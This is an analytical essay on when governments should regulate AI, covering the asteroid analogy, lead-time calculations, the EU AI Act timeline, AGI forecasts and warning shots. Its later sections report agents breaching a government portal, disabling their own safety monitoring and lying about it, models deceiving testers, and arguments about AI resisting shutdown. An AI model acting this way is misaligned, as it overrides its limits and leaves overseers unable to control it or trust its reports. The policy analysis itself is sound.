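The case for law is in one respect stronger for AI than the asteroid analogy suggests, because governments can regulate the companies building AI, whereas an asteroid has to be physically deflected. Bensinger and colleagues, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, say that governments should respond quickly if laboratories are building something likely to cause human extinction. This reasoning does not depend on their very high estimate of the danger, since telling people who are creating a risk to stop or take more care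 is an obvious remedy.

The arrival date of artificial general intelligence is not fixed. Astronomers can calculate when an asteroid will arrive but cannot delay it without deflecting it, whereas governments could in principle gain time by slowing AI development, perhaps by controlling the advanced chips that developers need. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes several proposals to treat chips much as nuclear treaties treat uranium and plutonium.

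In other ways, human involvement makes AI harder to stop. AI has investors, lobbyists and employees, unlike an asteroid. One successful deflection mission would protect every country, even those that paid nothing, and would not have to be repeated. Restraint in AI has to cover every developer capable of building the dangerous system and last as long as the danger does. Chevalier notes that countries could gain by restraining AI less than their rivals do, a temptation that hardly exists with asteroids.

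### AI safety has no proven equivalent of deflection

Engineers knew from basic physics before DART that hitting an asteroid would change its course, and the mission measured the effect on a harmless target. Chevalier thinks that, with several years' notice, it may eventually be possible to deflect an asteroid safely with near certainty, and describes the technology as much "better-defined" than anything available for reducing AI risk. Tegmark, who works on reducing AI risk, wrote that researchers had failed to develop a trustworthy plan for controlling superintelligence.

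Researchers also have nothing like Dimorphos to practise on. They can test a safety method on today's models, but a method that works on a weaker system may fail on a much stronger one, and nobody can build a harmless superintelligence to check. Planetary-defence engineers also do not have to plan for an asteroid that anticipates their actions and resists them. Russell argues that a superintelligent machine pursuing almost any objective would try to prevent people from switching it off, because it could not achieve the objective once it was off.

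Russell would treat the lack of a known method as a reason to start sooner. The governments in his asteroid analogy start early because they don't know how long a solution will take, and they would know even less if nobody had a method. This is a strong argument for research.

A legislature can require seat belts because engineers know how to make them, but it cannot usefully require a reliable way to control superintelligence until someone finds one. Until then, it can still make developers disclose what they know, let others test their models, protect those models from theft, or refrain from building certain systems. These measures may be worthwhile, but they are more like searching the sky and closing airspace than deflecting the asteroid.

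### Whom the safeguards restrain

Planetary defence imposes almost no burden on anyone except taxpayers. Nobody has to abandon a product or seek permission to run a business, and the programme has few opponents. Chevalier cites a 2023 survey in which only 9% of the adults questioned thought NASA should not do it, although she calculates that America spends little on it for the number of lives at stake. AI rules would stop particular companies from doing profitable things, so public support for planetary defence is poor evidence that people would accept the burdens of regulating AI.

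Planetary defence may itself become more restrictive. In April 2029 the asteroid Apophis will pass about 38,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth, and several teams want to send spacecraft to it. If an asteroid passes through one of the small regions near the Earth called keyholes, the Earth's gravity bends its orbit so that it hits the Earth years later. Boley and Byers (2021), in *Precautionary Planetary Defence*, point out that a spacecraft that accidentally hit an asteroid like Apophis could push it towards a keyhole. They want governments to coordinate these missions and, in extreme cases, to limit them severely. They also want regulators to make private companies consult the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group before receiving a launch licence.

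Boley and Byers stress that Apophis is not a threat and that they do not want severe limits on missions to it, and the advisory group cannot stop a launch. But their proposal leads to a closer analogy for AI than Russell's. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro mention a suggestion that people might one day move asteroids into Earth orbit to mine them for platinum and similar metals (*Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, 1994). Suppose that a company announced such a project. The asteroid would be valuable, people would be creating the danger, and a competitor might go ahead if the company held back. Few people would think it premature for a government to demand the company's calculations before launch.

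The mining example, unlike Russell's, supports regulation, but partly because the government's experts would know what to check. They could calculate the asteroid's path themselves and say whether the margin was wide enough, whereas nobody can yet do the equivalent for an AI model.

### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro's deeper worry was that planetary defence might be more dangerous than asteroids. They supported searching for asteroids. Within thirty years, a proposed $300 million network of six telescopes would find more than 95% of those at least a kilometre across. But Sagan and Ostro opposed building the means to deflect an asteroid until astronomers had found one that needed deflecting.

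Sagan and Ostro argued that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. At the time, astronomers knew of about a hundred asteroids a kilometre or more across that crossed the Earth's orbit, and one of these would pass close enough for someone to divert it into the planet only about once a century. If a search found nearly all of the estimated 2,000, an attacker might need to wait only a few years. The catalogue, though harmless by itself, would therefore make the ability to deflect asteroids more dangerous. Sagan and Ostro calculated that nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could put one known asteroid, 1991 OA, on a collision course when it passes near the Earth in 2070.

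Waiting, by contrast, seemed to carry almost no risk. They put the chance of a civilisation-disrupting impact in the next century at one in a few thousand, and expected the search to give decades or centuries of warning, during which the technology would become cheaper and safer. They thought the annual risk of misuse was unknown "but probably much higher". They based that last estimate on the examples of Hitler and Stalin rather than on orbital measurements. Asteroid policy therefore also has to rely on judgement when it must account for human intentions.

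Later writers have found the threat less convincing. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, an analysis for the charity Founders Pledge, argues that aiming an asteroid at the Earth is much harder than deflecting one, because a defender only has to make it miss. Sagan and Ostro had accepted that aiming was harder, but not by orders of magnitude. The analysis adds that the asteroid would take months to arrive, so defenders could push it off course again. States that want to threaten their enemies already have nuclear missiles, and biological weapons would be cheaper for a group that wanted to kill as many people as possible. The analysis is better at explaining why hardly anyone would want such a weapon than at showing that nobody could build one.

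Their advice to wait also depends on the asteroid's size. It makes sense for the kilometre-wide objects that mainly concerned them, which astronomers can find long in advance, but less sense for smaller ones. Astronomers found 2024 YR4, which could have devastated a city, less than eight years before its possible impact.

Sagan illustrated the general problem with the story of Camarina, a Greek city in ancient Sicily. In Skeptic's retelling, the inhabitants drained a marsh to improve public health, but the marsh had been protecting them from their enemies, who then destroyed the city.

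AI safeguards could do similar damage. Hatz describes a model of technology races in which investment in safety can increase the overall danger, because developers who feel safer release less mature systems sooner. A method for making AI follow instructions reliably would also work for a dictator. This problem is worse for AI than for planetary defence, because almost every direction in which someone can push an asteroid is harmless, while an obedient AI is as easy to use for a bad purpose as for a good one. Tests for dangerous abilities can show attackers which models are worth stealing, and a government agency with the power to decide who may build superintelligence would be a target for anyone who wanted to control that technology.

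Safeguards are still worth pursuing. Sagan and Ostro separated measures that reveal a danger, such as telescopes, from measures that give someone a new power, such as deflection. They wanted the first kind early and the second only when necessary. Applied to AI, this would favour reporting and testing, with tight control over the results, ahead of a single state-run superintelligence project. But Sagan and Ostro could postpone deflection because they expected decades of warning, and nobody can promise that much warning for AI.

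### What the analogy leaves to other arguments

The asteroid analogy defeats the claim that a danger decades away needs no attention yet, but few opponents of regulation still rely on that claim. The analogy is much weaker against the objection that nobody knows what rules to write, because the task in planetary defence is already clear, which is to deflect the asteroid away from Earth.

Hatz argues that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons can be instructive, for instance when they show that a successful nuclear policy is unlikely to work for AI. The failures of the asteroid analogy can help in the same way. They show that advocates of regulation must explain why public research money is not enough, what developers would have to do before anyone has a proven method of control, and why the expected protection is worth the benefits that people might lose or have to wait for. Advocates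 must also show that preparation takes a long time. Russell could assume this for his asteroid, but for AI it depends on how long it takes to write laws, train inspectors and develop safety methods.

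## The argument from lead time

Lead time is the time between starting on a safeguard and having it work. If AGI arrives at time *T* and a safeguard has a lead time of *L* years, work on the safeguard must start by

$$T - L$$

For example, if AGI were certain to arrive in 2035 and a testing system took six years to build, governments would have to begin by 2029. In practice nobody knows *T*, and *L* is uncertain too. For work that starts at time *S*, the chance of being ready is therefore

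$$P(\text{ready}) = P(T > S + L)$$

The odds in the table are invented to show how the formula works, and are not a forecast.

| When AGI arrives, counting from today | Invented probability |
|---|---|
| Within 2 years | 20% |
| Between 2 and 5 years | 30% |
| Between 5 and 8 years | 20% |
| After 8 years, or never | 30% |

A safeguard that takes two years to develop, if started today, would be late only if AGI arrived within two years, so it has an 80% chance of being ready in time. A safeguard that takes five years has a 50% chance. If the government waits three years before starting, the chances fall to 50% and 30%. If it thinks the two lead times are equally likely, its chance of being ready in time is 65% if it starts today and 40% if it waits.

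The loss from delaying a safeguard is the probability that AGI arrives after the safeguard would have been ready without the delay but before it is ready with it. If AGI were almost certain to arrive within two years, a safeguard that takes five years to build would almost certainly be late whether work started now or in three years. Very short forecasts are therefore a reason to hurry with safeguards that take months, but they weaken the case for assigning scarce staff to ones that take five years.

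The formula treats a safeguard as either working or useless, although a half-trained inspectorate is probably better than none. It also leaves out the drawbacks of starting early and assumes that the danger arrives with AGI. Some dangers, such as automated hacking, may come sooner, and anyone who thinks AGI is already here would have to replace *T* with a later danger. *S* is the date when work begins. For a law, that is when someone starts drafting it, usually years before it binds any company.

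### How long the EU AI Act has taken

The EU AI Act is the best evidence of how long a broad AI law takes, because it has been through almost every stage.

| Date | Step | Years since proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| June 2023 | European Parliament votes to add duties for foundation models | 2.1 |
| December 2023 | Parliament and member states agree on the main terms | 2.6 |
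| August 2024 | The Act enters into force | 3.3 |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models begin | 4.3 |
| August 2026 | The Commission's AI Office can enforce those duties | 5.3 |
| December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin | 6.6 |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems inside products begin | 7.3 |

The 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act sorted AI systems by their intended use, so a program that ranked job applicants would count as high-risk but a spam filter would not. General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly because people can use one model for almost anything. The member states started adding provisions for general-purpose AI in 2022. Parliament added binding duties for "foundation models", a similar category, in June 2023, half a year after ChatGPT appeared. France, Germany and Italy then proposed replacing these duties with codes of conduct,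 but the final Act kept the duties.

For general-purpose models, the EU's lead time was 5.3 years from the original proposal, or about three years from Parliament's vote. Parliament was amending a bill already halfway through the legislative process, so a separate law begun in 2023 would probably have taken longer than that.

The rules for high-risk systems have taken longer still. Companies were supposed to show that they complied by following technical standards, but the European standards bodies didn't finish them in time. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay of more than a year for systems that do things such as analyse CVs or assess loan applications (Euronews, 2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), dated 8 July, made the delay law. The regulation was published on 24 July and took effect three days later, less than a week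 before many of the high-risk duties were due to begin. The lawmakers gave two main reasons: the standards were late, and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, work on the standards continued after the vote.

The Act took 3.3 years to become law, and its rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will apply 3.3 years after that. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila et al., 2025) surveyed 29 European specialists in mid-2024, before the Act was in force. They broadly agreed that the Act's long-term success would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details. The panel was small and had few members from industry, but the delays since then support its view.

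Some of this time was avoidable. Lawmakers gave companies a period to adapt, and the postponement was partly an economic choice. A minister called the delay a step towards "a more competitive European Union" in a statement on *Artificial Intelligence*, a page on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). A government that treated AI as an emergency could move faster, though it would still need standards and inspectors.

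A testing institute can be ready much sooner. Britain announced a £100 million taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, later said that when he arrived that June, the department employed one full-time researcher in the field. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November and published its first results from testing models in May 2024, about thirteen months after the announcement. It had money and the prime minister's support, so other countries may take longer. It also depended on companies to give it access to their models, and a law requiring access would have had its own lead time.

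These cases suggest a lead time of about a year for a basic ability to test models and three to seven years for a broad law. Nobody can estimate the lead time for a reliable method of controlling superintelligence, because no such method exists yet.

### What the evidence suggests about when AGI will arrive

The Epoch Capabilities Index, run by the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, first appeared in September 2024. Since then, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. The rate for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year.

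In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record score of 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Claude Fable 5 had scored 162 in June, and a trend of 14 points a year would have raised the best score to about 168 by November, so the new model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Bogaart and colleagues warn that this is only one data point. The index is good evidence that progress has not slowed, but it cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because no score on it corresponds to AGI.

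Progress could become much faster if AI took over AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's attempt to test whether it can. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips, but no internet access. It asked each model to invent a training technique, then compared each result with a technique that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

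Neither model came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. After correcting for that and excluding gains from rerunning experiments, the researchers put the figure at 15%. Fable 5 produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and their reports barely disclosed this or omitted it. Two newer models also failed to match the human paper's results, though they had probably been trained on it.

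Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from automating AI R&D", though they call recent progress exceptionally fast. Their result is evidence that full automation had not arrived by the autumn. It is weaker evidence about 2027 or 2028, because it comes from one task and because AI can speed up research by writing code and running experiments long before it can invent techniques by itself.

Forecasters differ widely on how soon advanced AI will arrive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that earlier in 2026 he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. By November, Patel (2026) expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published later that month, the researcher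 Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040. His opponent, Daniel Kokotajlo, put the chance of such an explosion before 2029 above 50%. The safety researcher Paul Christiano has given one of the highest estimates, a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government would arrive within a year (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

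These forecasts are for something more demanding than AGI, so AGI should arrive by the predicted dates, and perhaps well before.

Suppose the danger comes with the intelligence explosion and work starts now, in December 2026. A two-year safeguard would be ready at the end of 2028. It would have about an 80% chance of being in time on Erdil's estimate, and less than 50% on Kokotajlo's. A law started now that moved at the pace of the EU's rules for general-purpose models would be enforceable in early 2032. That would be too late if Patel is right, but probably in time if full automation comes around Erdil's median date.

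Patel's forecast moved by years within a few months, so it could easily move again. But the argument from lead time doesn't depend on whether he is right. Erdil is the more sceptical of the two debaters, and even on his figures, a safeguard that takes two years to put in place has a one-in-five chance of being late if work begins today. He and Kokotajlo agreed that society needs a workable plan in either case.

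### Why action could become harder with time

So far the calculation has treated a safeguard ready a month before AGI as being as good as one ready years earlier. That would be wrong if the same measure became harder to impose or less effective over time.

People and businesses come to depend on AI as they build their routines around it. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that near-daily use of AI had more than doubled and that the price of a given level of performance was falling faster than for any earlier transformative technology. If thousands of companies run their billing or customer service on one model, a regulator that orders its withdrawal will harm people who did nothing wrong.

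Dependence also makes failures worse. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that a small defect in a widely used model can spread to every product built on it, and that failures can cascade between connected systems, as when a power cut brings down the internet, which causes further power cuts. Entrenchment mainly hinders bans and recalls. A regulator can still make a company report accidents once millions of people rely on its product.

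As AI companies grow, they have more money to spend on lobbying and more to lose from regulation. Ojanen and colleagues write that leading AI companies often use talk of a race to AGI to limit oversight. The politics of the EU's AI Act changed while it was being negotiated. Mistral, France's best-known AI company, did not exist when the Commission proposed the Act in 2021. By late 2023 it was lobbying against strict duties for general-purpose models like its own, and the French government was resisting them too. The duties still passed, and the public may also demand more regulation as it sees more of the technology. Industry influence is a reason to expect that regulation will be harder to pass later, but it doesn't show that governments would fail to pass it.

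**Released weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A developer that publishes the weights cannot retrieve the copies other people have downloaded. Bogaart and colleagues describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, built working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, with no human help. It worked out the weaknesses from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but users had not yet received. The researchers ran the test offline and could not repeat the result with Google's Chrome browser. Even so, a law passed tomorrow could restrict the next such model but could not recall GLM 5.3, which makes released weights the clearest case among the four mechanisms of late action failing outright.

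In late November Britain's AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI. AI agents already write code and run experiments, while people set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. The institute warned that further automation could make capabilities advance faster than anyone can measure them or develop safeguards, though it also saw reasons why progress might slow. In June Anthropic said, in a statement quoted by The Decoder, that full self-improvement "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for".

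This would bring *T* closer without shortening *L* by as much. AI could help officials write tests and draft rules, but parliaments would still have to debate and vote, and companies would need time to comply. Experts disagree about how far the automation will go. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026), based on a July 2025 workshop, traces much of their disagreement to different assumptions.

Kolt and colleagues conclude that the case for a drastic measure can weaken even as the evidence of danger grows. Closing a border early in a pandemic may keep a disease out, but closing it achieves little once the disease is inside. Both sides of the debate could use this conclusion, because it supports early action but also means that a government that has missed its chance should not impose the measure anyway. Once the weights of a dangerous model are public, for instance, the government would do better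 to focus on getting security fixes to users faster.

### The warning of 2024 and what has changed

The best-known academic statement of the argument from lead time is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, published in *Science* in May 2024. Its 25 authors, who included Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, thought that AI might outperform people across many critical fields within that decade or the next. They argued that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation".

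They gave no calculation for that comparison, which is more plausible for research and for hiring inspectors than for binding rules.

Bengio and colleagues mainly proposed strict requirements that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities, and relax if progress is slow. This is a sensible response to an uncertain *T*, because a legislature can do the slow work of drafting and debating the rules before anyone knows when they will be needed. It works only if someone can detect when a model has reached those capabilities. They acknowledged that tests could sometimes reveal a dangerous ability but could not reliably rule one out. They also doubted that governments could build enough expertise quickly, so they wanted developers to carry the burden of showing that their systems were safe.

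Since then the technology has moved faster than most laws. In 2024 the authors could describe AI systems as having limited autonomy, but AI agents now carry out research experiments at the companies that build them. The EU gave the AI Act its final approval the day after the paper came out, and its duties for general-purpose models became enforceable in August 2026. ComplexDiscovery reported that the postponement left that date in place. By contrast, in January 2025 President Trump revoked a US executive order from October 2023 that had required some developers to report to the government. Britain's institute has shown that a government can hire capable testers within a year or so, which partly answers the authors' doubt about expertise but not their doubt about the tests themselves.

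### Whether slow adoption leaves enough time

Narayanan and Kapoor, who criticised numerical estimates of AI risk, argue more broadly against urgency in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat the invention of AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products across the economy as separate stages. Adoption is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and production lines around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society too. They want governments to make society more resilient to harm and to learn from how people use AI, and they oppose drastic restrictions on developing it.

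If they are right, a safeguard needs to be ready only by the time a harm arrives, which may be long after *T*. In the invented example, suppose the harm comes three years after AGI. A safeguard that takes five years to prepare, started today, would then be late only if AGI arrived within two years, and its chance of being ready in time would rise from 50% to 80%.

Many people's experience at work supports Narayanan and Kapoor. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a reader who uses AI every day complains that they see nothing like the gains Patel describes. Patel accepts that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this limits their usefulness in ordinary jobs. The rapid growth in near-daily use doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, because someone can consult a chatbot every morning in an office that otherwise works as it did in 2020.

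Slow adoption gives regulators time to deal with harms that grow as organisations adopt AI, such as mass unemployment or unfair loan decisions. It gives much less protection against harms that need only one user. An attacker with GLM 5.3 doesn't have to wait for banks and hospitals to reorganise. In the Firefox experiment, slow adoption helped the attacker, since users were exposed only because they did not yet have fixes that the developers had already written. AI research is another exception, because the companies that build the models can use them in their own laboratories immediately. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument therefore justifies waiting on many rules about how businesses use AI, but not on security or on oversight of what developers do internally.

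### Whether governments could act fast in a crisis

Another objection is that *L* is not fixed. The AI Act took years partly because nothing forced anyone to hurry, and governments can move much faster when frightened. In early 2020, many closed schools and borders within weeks. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the American government used export controls in June 2026 to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 from public access.

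The EU can also act quickly. The law that postponed the high-risk rules took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. It also introduced a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Lawmakers added the ban after a scandal around the turn of the year over such images made with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Parliament approved the law in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The ban applied from December.

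These examples show that five years is not a minimum. But in both AI cases, officials relied on existing powers or legislation. The American government had its export-control powers, and the EU had both an AI Act to amend and a bill on its way through Parliament. Without these, each would have had to start from a much earlier stage. The measures were also simple to state, since one withdrew a model and the other banned a kind of image. A government can order a company to switch off a model overnight, but developing a reliable test for dangerous abilities or training a hundred inspectors takes longer.

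The possibility of fast action therefore gives governments less reason to pass every detailed rule now and more reason to prepare the legal powers and expert staff they would need in an emergency. Fast action also helps only if something alarms governments while they can still address it.

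## Whether there will be a clear warning in time

Waiting to regulate AI is reasonable if a clear sign of danger will come while governments can still act on it. People who oppose early rules often expect a warning shot from AI, meaning a harmful or alarming event that falls short of catastrophe but shows a danger is real and could prompt action.

A warning shot is useful only if it happens before the catastrophe, people with power recognise that it is serious, they trace it to the right cause, and they respond in a fitting way soon enough. Each step can fail, and the chances multiply:

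$$P(\text{useful}) = P(\text{occurs})\times P(\text{recognised})\times P(\text{right cause})\times P(\text{fitting response in time})$$

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. If all four were 80%, a figure chosen only for illustration, a warning would be useful about 41% of the time.

If a government waits for a warning before it starts work on a safeguard, the warning has to come early enough for it to finish the safeguard before the danger arrives. A year's notice would be plenty for withdrawing a product, but far too little for a law that took as long as the EU's AI Act.

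A warning shot differs from a "fire alarm", which is a signal that everyone agrees means AGI is close. *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?* gives an example of each. An AI trying to break out of a laboratory would be a warning shot. An AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be a fire alarm, but only if people widely agreed that general human-level reasoning would soon follow.

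### Yudkowsky's fire-alarm argument

The fire-alarm comparison dates from 2017, when Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* argued that no such signal would come. It begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. Students filled in a questionnaire in groups of three while smoke poured into the room. In five of the eight groups nobody reported it, even when it made them cough. Of the students who were alone, 75% reacted, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care. Nobody wanted to be the one who panicked over nothing, so each student looked at the others, who seemed calm.

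Yudkowsky pointed out that smoke under a door is a better sign of fire than a ringing alarm. He could not remember an alarm that had turned out to be real. People still leave when one rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for walking out. He expected AI to produce many warning signs, but none that would make it socially safe to act.

He argued in part that even the people closest to a breakthrough often fail to foresee it. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. Researchers tend to judge how far away AGI is by how hard their own work feels, but work at the frontier always feels hard, even when a breakthrough is close.

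At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that AGI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered, one suggesting unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything and the other scoring highly on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. Yudkowsky concluded that people who could say so little about the next two years had no basis for confidence about the next ten.

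Milestones do not give much warning, because people reinterpret them once a machine has passed them. Yudkowsky wrote that when the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without anything like general intelligence.

The last nine years have supported his view of milestones. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but this did not produce a consensus that AGI was near. Experts still disagree about whether AGI is already here, so they are unlikely to agree that it is two years away.

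Some of his other evidence is weaker. He cited a survey in which one group of AI researchers gave a median of 121 years for full automation of all occupations, while another group, asked a nearly identical question about tasks, gave 44. He took the gap as a sign that the respondents were guessing. Readers commenting on the essay pointed out that the first group had just estimated dates for several specific occupations, which may have pushed their final answer later. Wright and Fermi are also only two cases, and people don't tell stories about experts who said "decades" and were right.

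He also treated an alarm as something that events have to provide, but people can set one up in advance, as they do with fire alarms in buildings. Another reader observed that people obey alarms partly because schools have drilled them to since childhood. The astronomers' 1% rule for asteroid notices is an alarm set up in advance, so no official had to worry about looking foolish when 2024 YR4 turned out to be harmless. AI has no measured probability on which to base such a rule, but governments could still agree on a public test result that would trigger action, as long as they did so before the danger was obvious.

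Yudkowsky instead argued that people could either act without an alarm or wait, and that waiting would mean doing nothing "until it's too late to help much, in the best case". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute quoted this argument in its *October 2017 Newsletter*.

### How people could waste a warning

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares describe a pattern they call *The Lemoine Effect* in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed after saying that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In this pattern, the most easily alarmed person raises a concern too early, and others rightly dismiss it. When the technology improves and the concern becomes reasonable, people have learned to ignore it.

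Yudkowsky and Soares give several examples of warnings that, in their view, changed nothing. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic deceived the researchers testing them, and a system built by the company Sakana tried to edit its own code to give itself more time. All of these systems were too weak to do serious harm, and nobody knows whether they were scheming or acting out a familiar story about rogue AI. But Yudkowsky and Soares remember people saying, around 2010, that the world would surely take notice if an AI lied to its creators or tried to escape.

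People could draw the wrong lesson even from a real disaster. In *Will there be warning shots?* Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any visible disaster will probably involve a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could say that the real problem was terrorists and that the world urgently needed a more powerful AI to defend against pandemics.

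Their example of a wasted warning is COVID-19. They think the mere possibility that the virus came from a laboratory should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, yet by August 2025 such work was continuing largely unrestricted worldwide. Their other example is the invasion of Iraq after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Iraq's government had little to do with the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to overthrow it, and the attacks gave them an excuse. In both cases the response depended heavily on what influential people had wanted beforehand.

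They also doubt that AI companies could learn enough from an accident. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. The engineers could do this because they understood every part of the spacecraft. When a model misbehaves, its developer usually retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out why it happened.

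The Lemoine effect rests on a handful of anecdotes, but it leads to a testable prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that when AIs try a little harder to escape, "it won't be news".

### The case for expecting many small warnings

The opposing view is that AI will become dangerous gradually, with weak systems doing small harms before strong ones can do large harms, and that governments will respond as they go. Democracies are meant to work this way. Voters see a problem and demand action, and lawmakers write a rule based on what went wrong. The American law on drug trials that followed thalidomide is a good example, because people recognised the warning, traced it to the right cause and responded sensibly. But the law came too late for the babies whose injuries prompted it.

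Many small warnings would be far more useful than one. If each had an independent 41% chance of producing a good response, three would give a 79% chance that at least one did, and with enough warnings a good response would be almost certain. The Lemoine effect is a reason to doubt that the warnings are independent. Suppose each ignored warning halved the chance that people would respond well to the next. Three warnings would then give a 58% chance of a good response, and further warnings would never raise it above about 62%. So the two sides disagree partly about whether people become more worried or more complacent after each warning.

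The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has argued that there will be warning signs before AGI, which he calls "canaries" after the birds that once warned miners of gas. A reader replies in *New article from Oren Etzioni* that this would be reassuring if the warnings came long before AGI, but that other experts expect much less time. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea of a smooth progression, writing that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet.

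The gradual view is more convincing for some dangers than for others. Fraud and hacking should grow as models become more skilled, and the victims will notice. There would be much less warning of a system that can hide its aims until it is strong enough to resist correction, because its earlier good behaviour would look like evidence of safety.

### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). In one June case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that nobody told the Australian government until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident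 "completely unacceptable".

This incident came close to an ideal warning shot. It did little damage, involved an AI agent acting on a real government system, and alarmed a head of government. But officials did not hear of it for about three months, and they could not act on it until they did. People who want to wait for evidence before regulating AI therefore have a particular reason to support a duty to report incidents quickly.

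On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted this difficulty. If the developer cannot explain why an agent switched off its monitoring, a legislature will struggle to write a rule against the cause, though it could still require monitoring that an agent cannot switch off.

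Their prediction that nobody would care has been less accurate. Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, reports that OpenAI rewrote its safety rules after an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, exposed "aggressive rogue AI swarms". OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had slowed some development over safety concerns, then resumed after adding safeguards. In July they also backed a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown of risky jumps in capability. The incidents were widely reported. However, the firms responsible made these changes voluntarily, and each decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

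### The September statements about extinction

On 8 September several Anthropic researchers warned publicly that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of this within the next decade above 10%. Senator Bernie Sanders responded by urging senators to meet about the danger, as Scribner reports. Six days later President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (2026).

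Trump's word implies deliberate deception, which nothing in the exchange supports. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made a better sceptical argument, that all such estimates rest on personal judgement. Hubinger's concern deserves some weight because his work at Anthropic gives him access to models that outsiders have not seen, but readers cannot check how he got from those models to 10%.

The statements were therefore poor evidence of how large the risk is. They may have mattered more for the reason Yudkowsky thought fire alarms matter, which is that they let people respond to a danger without looking foolish. A senator can more easily discuss human extinction when employees of a leading developer have raised it first. But a fire alarm works because everyone accepts what it means, and a senator and the president reacted to these statements in opposite ways within a week.

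### The American response to Mythos and Fable

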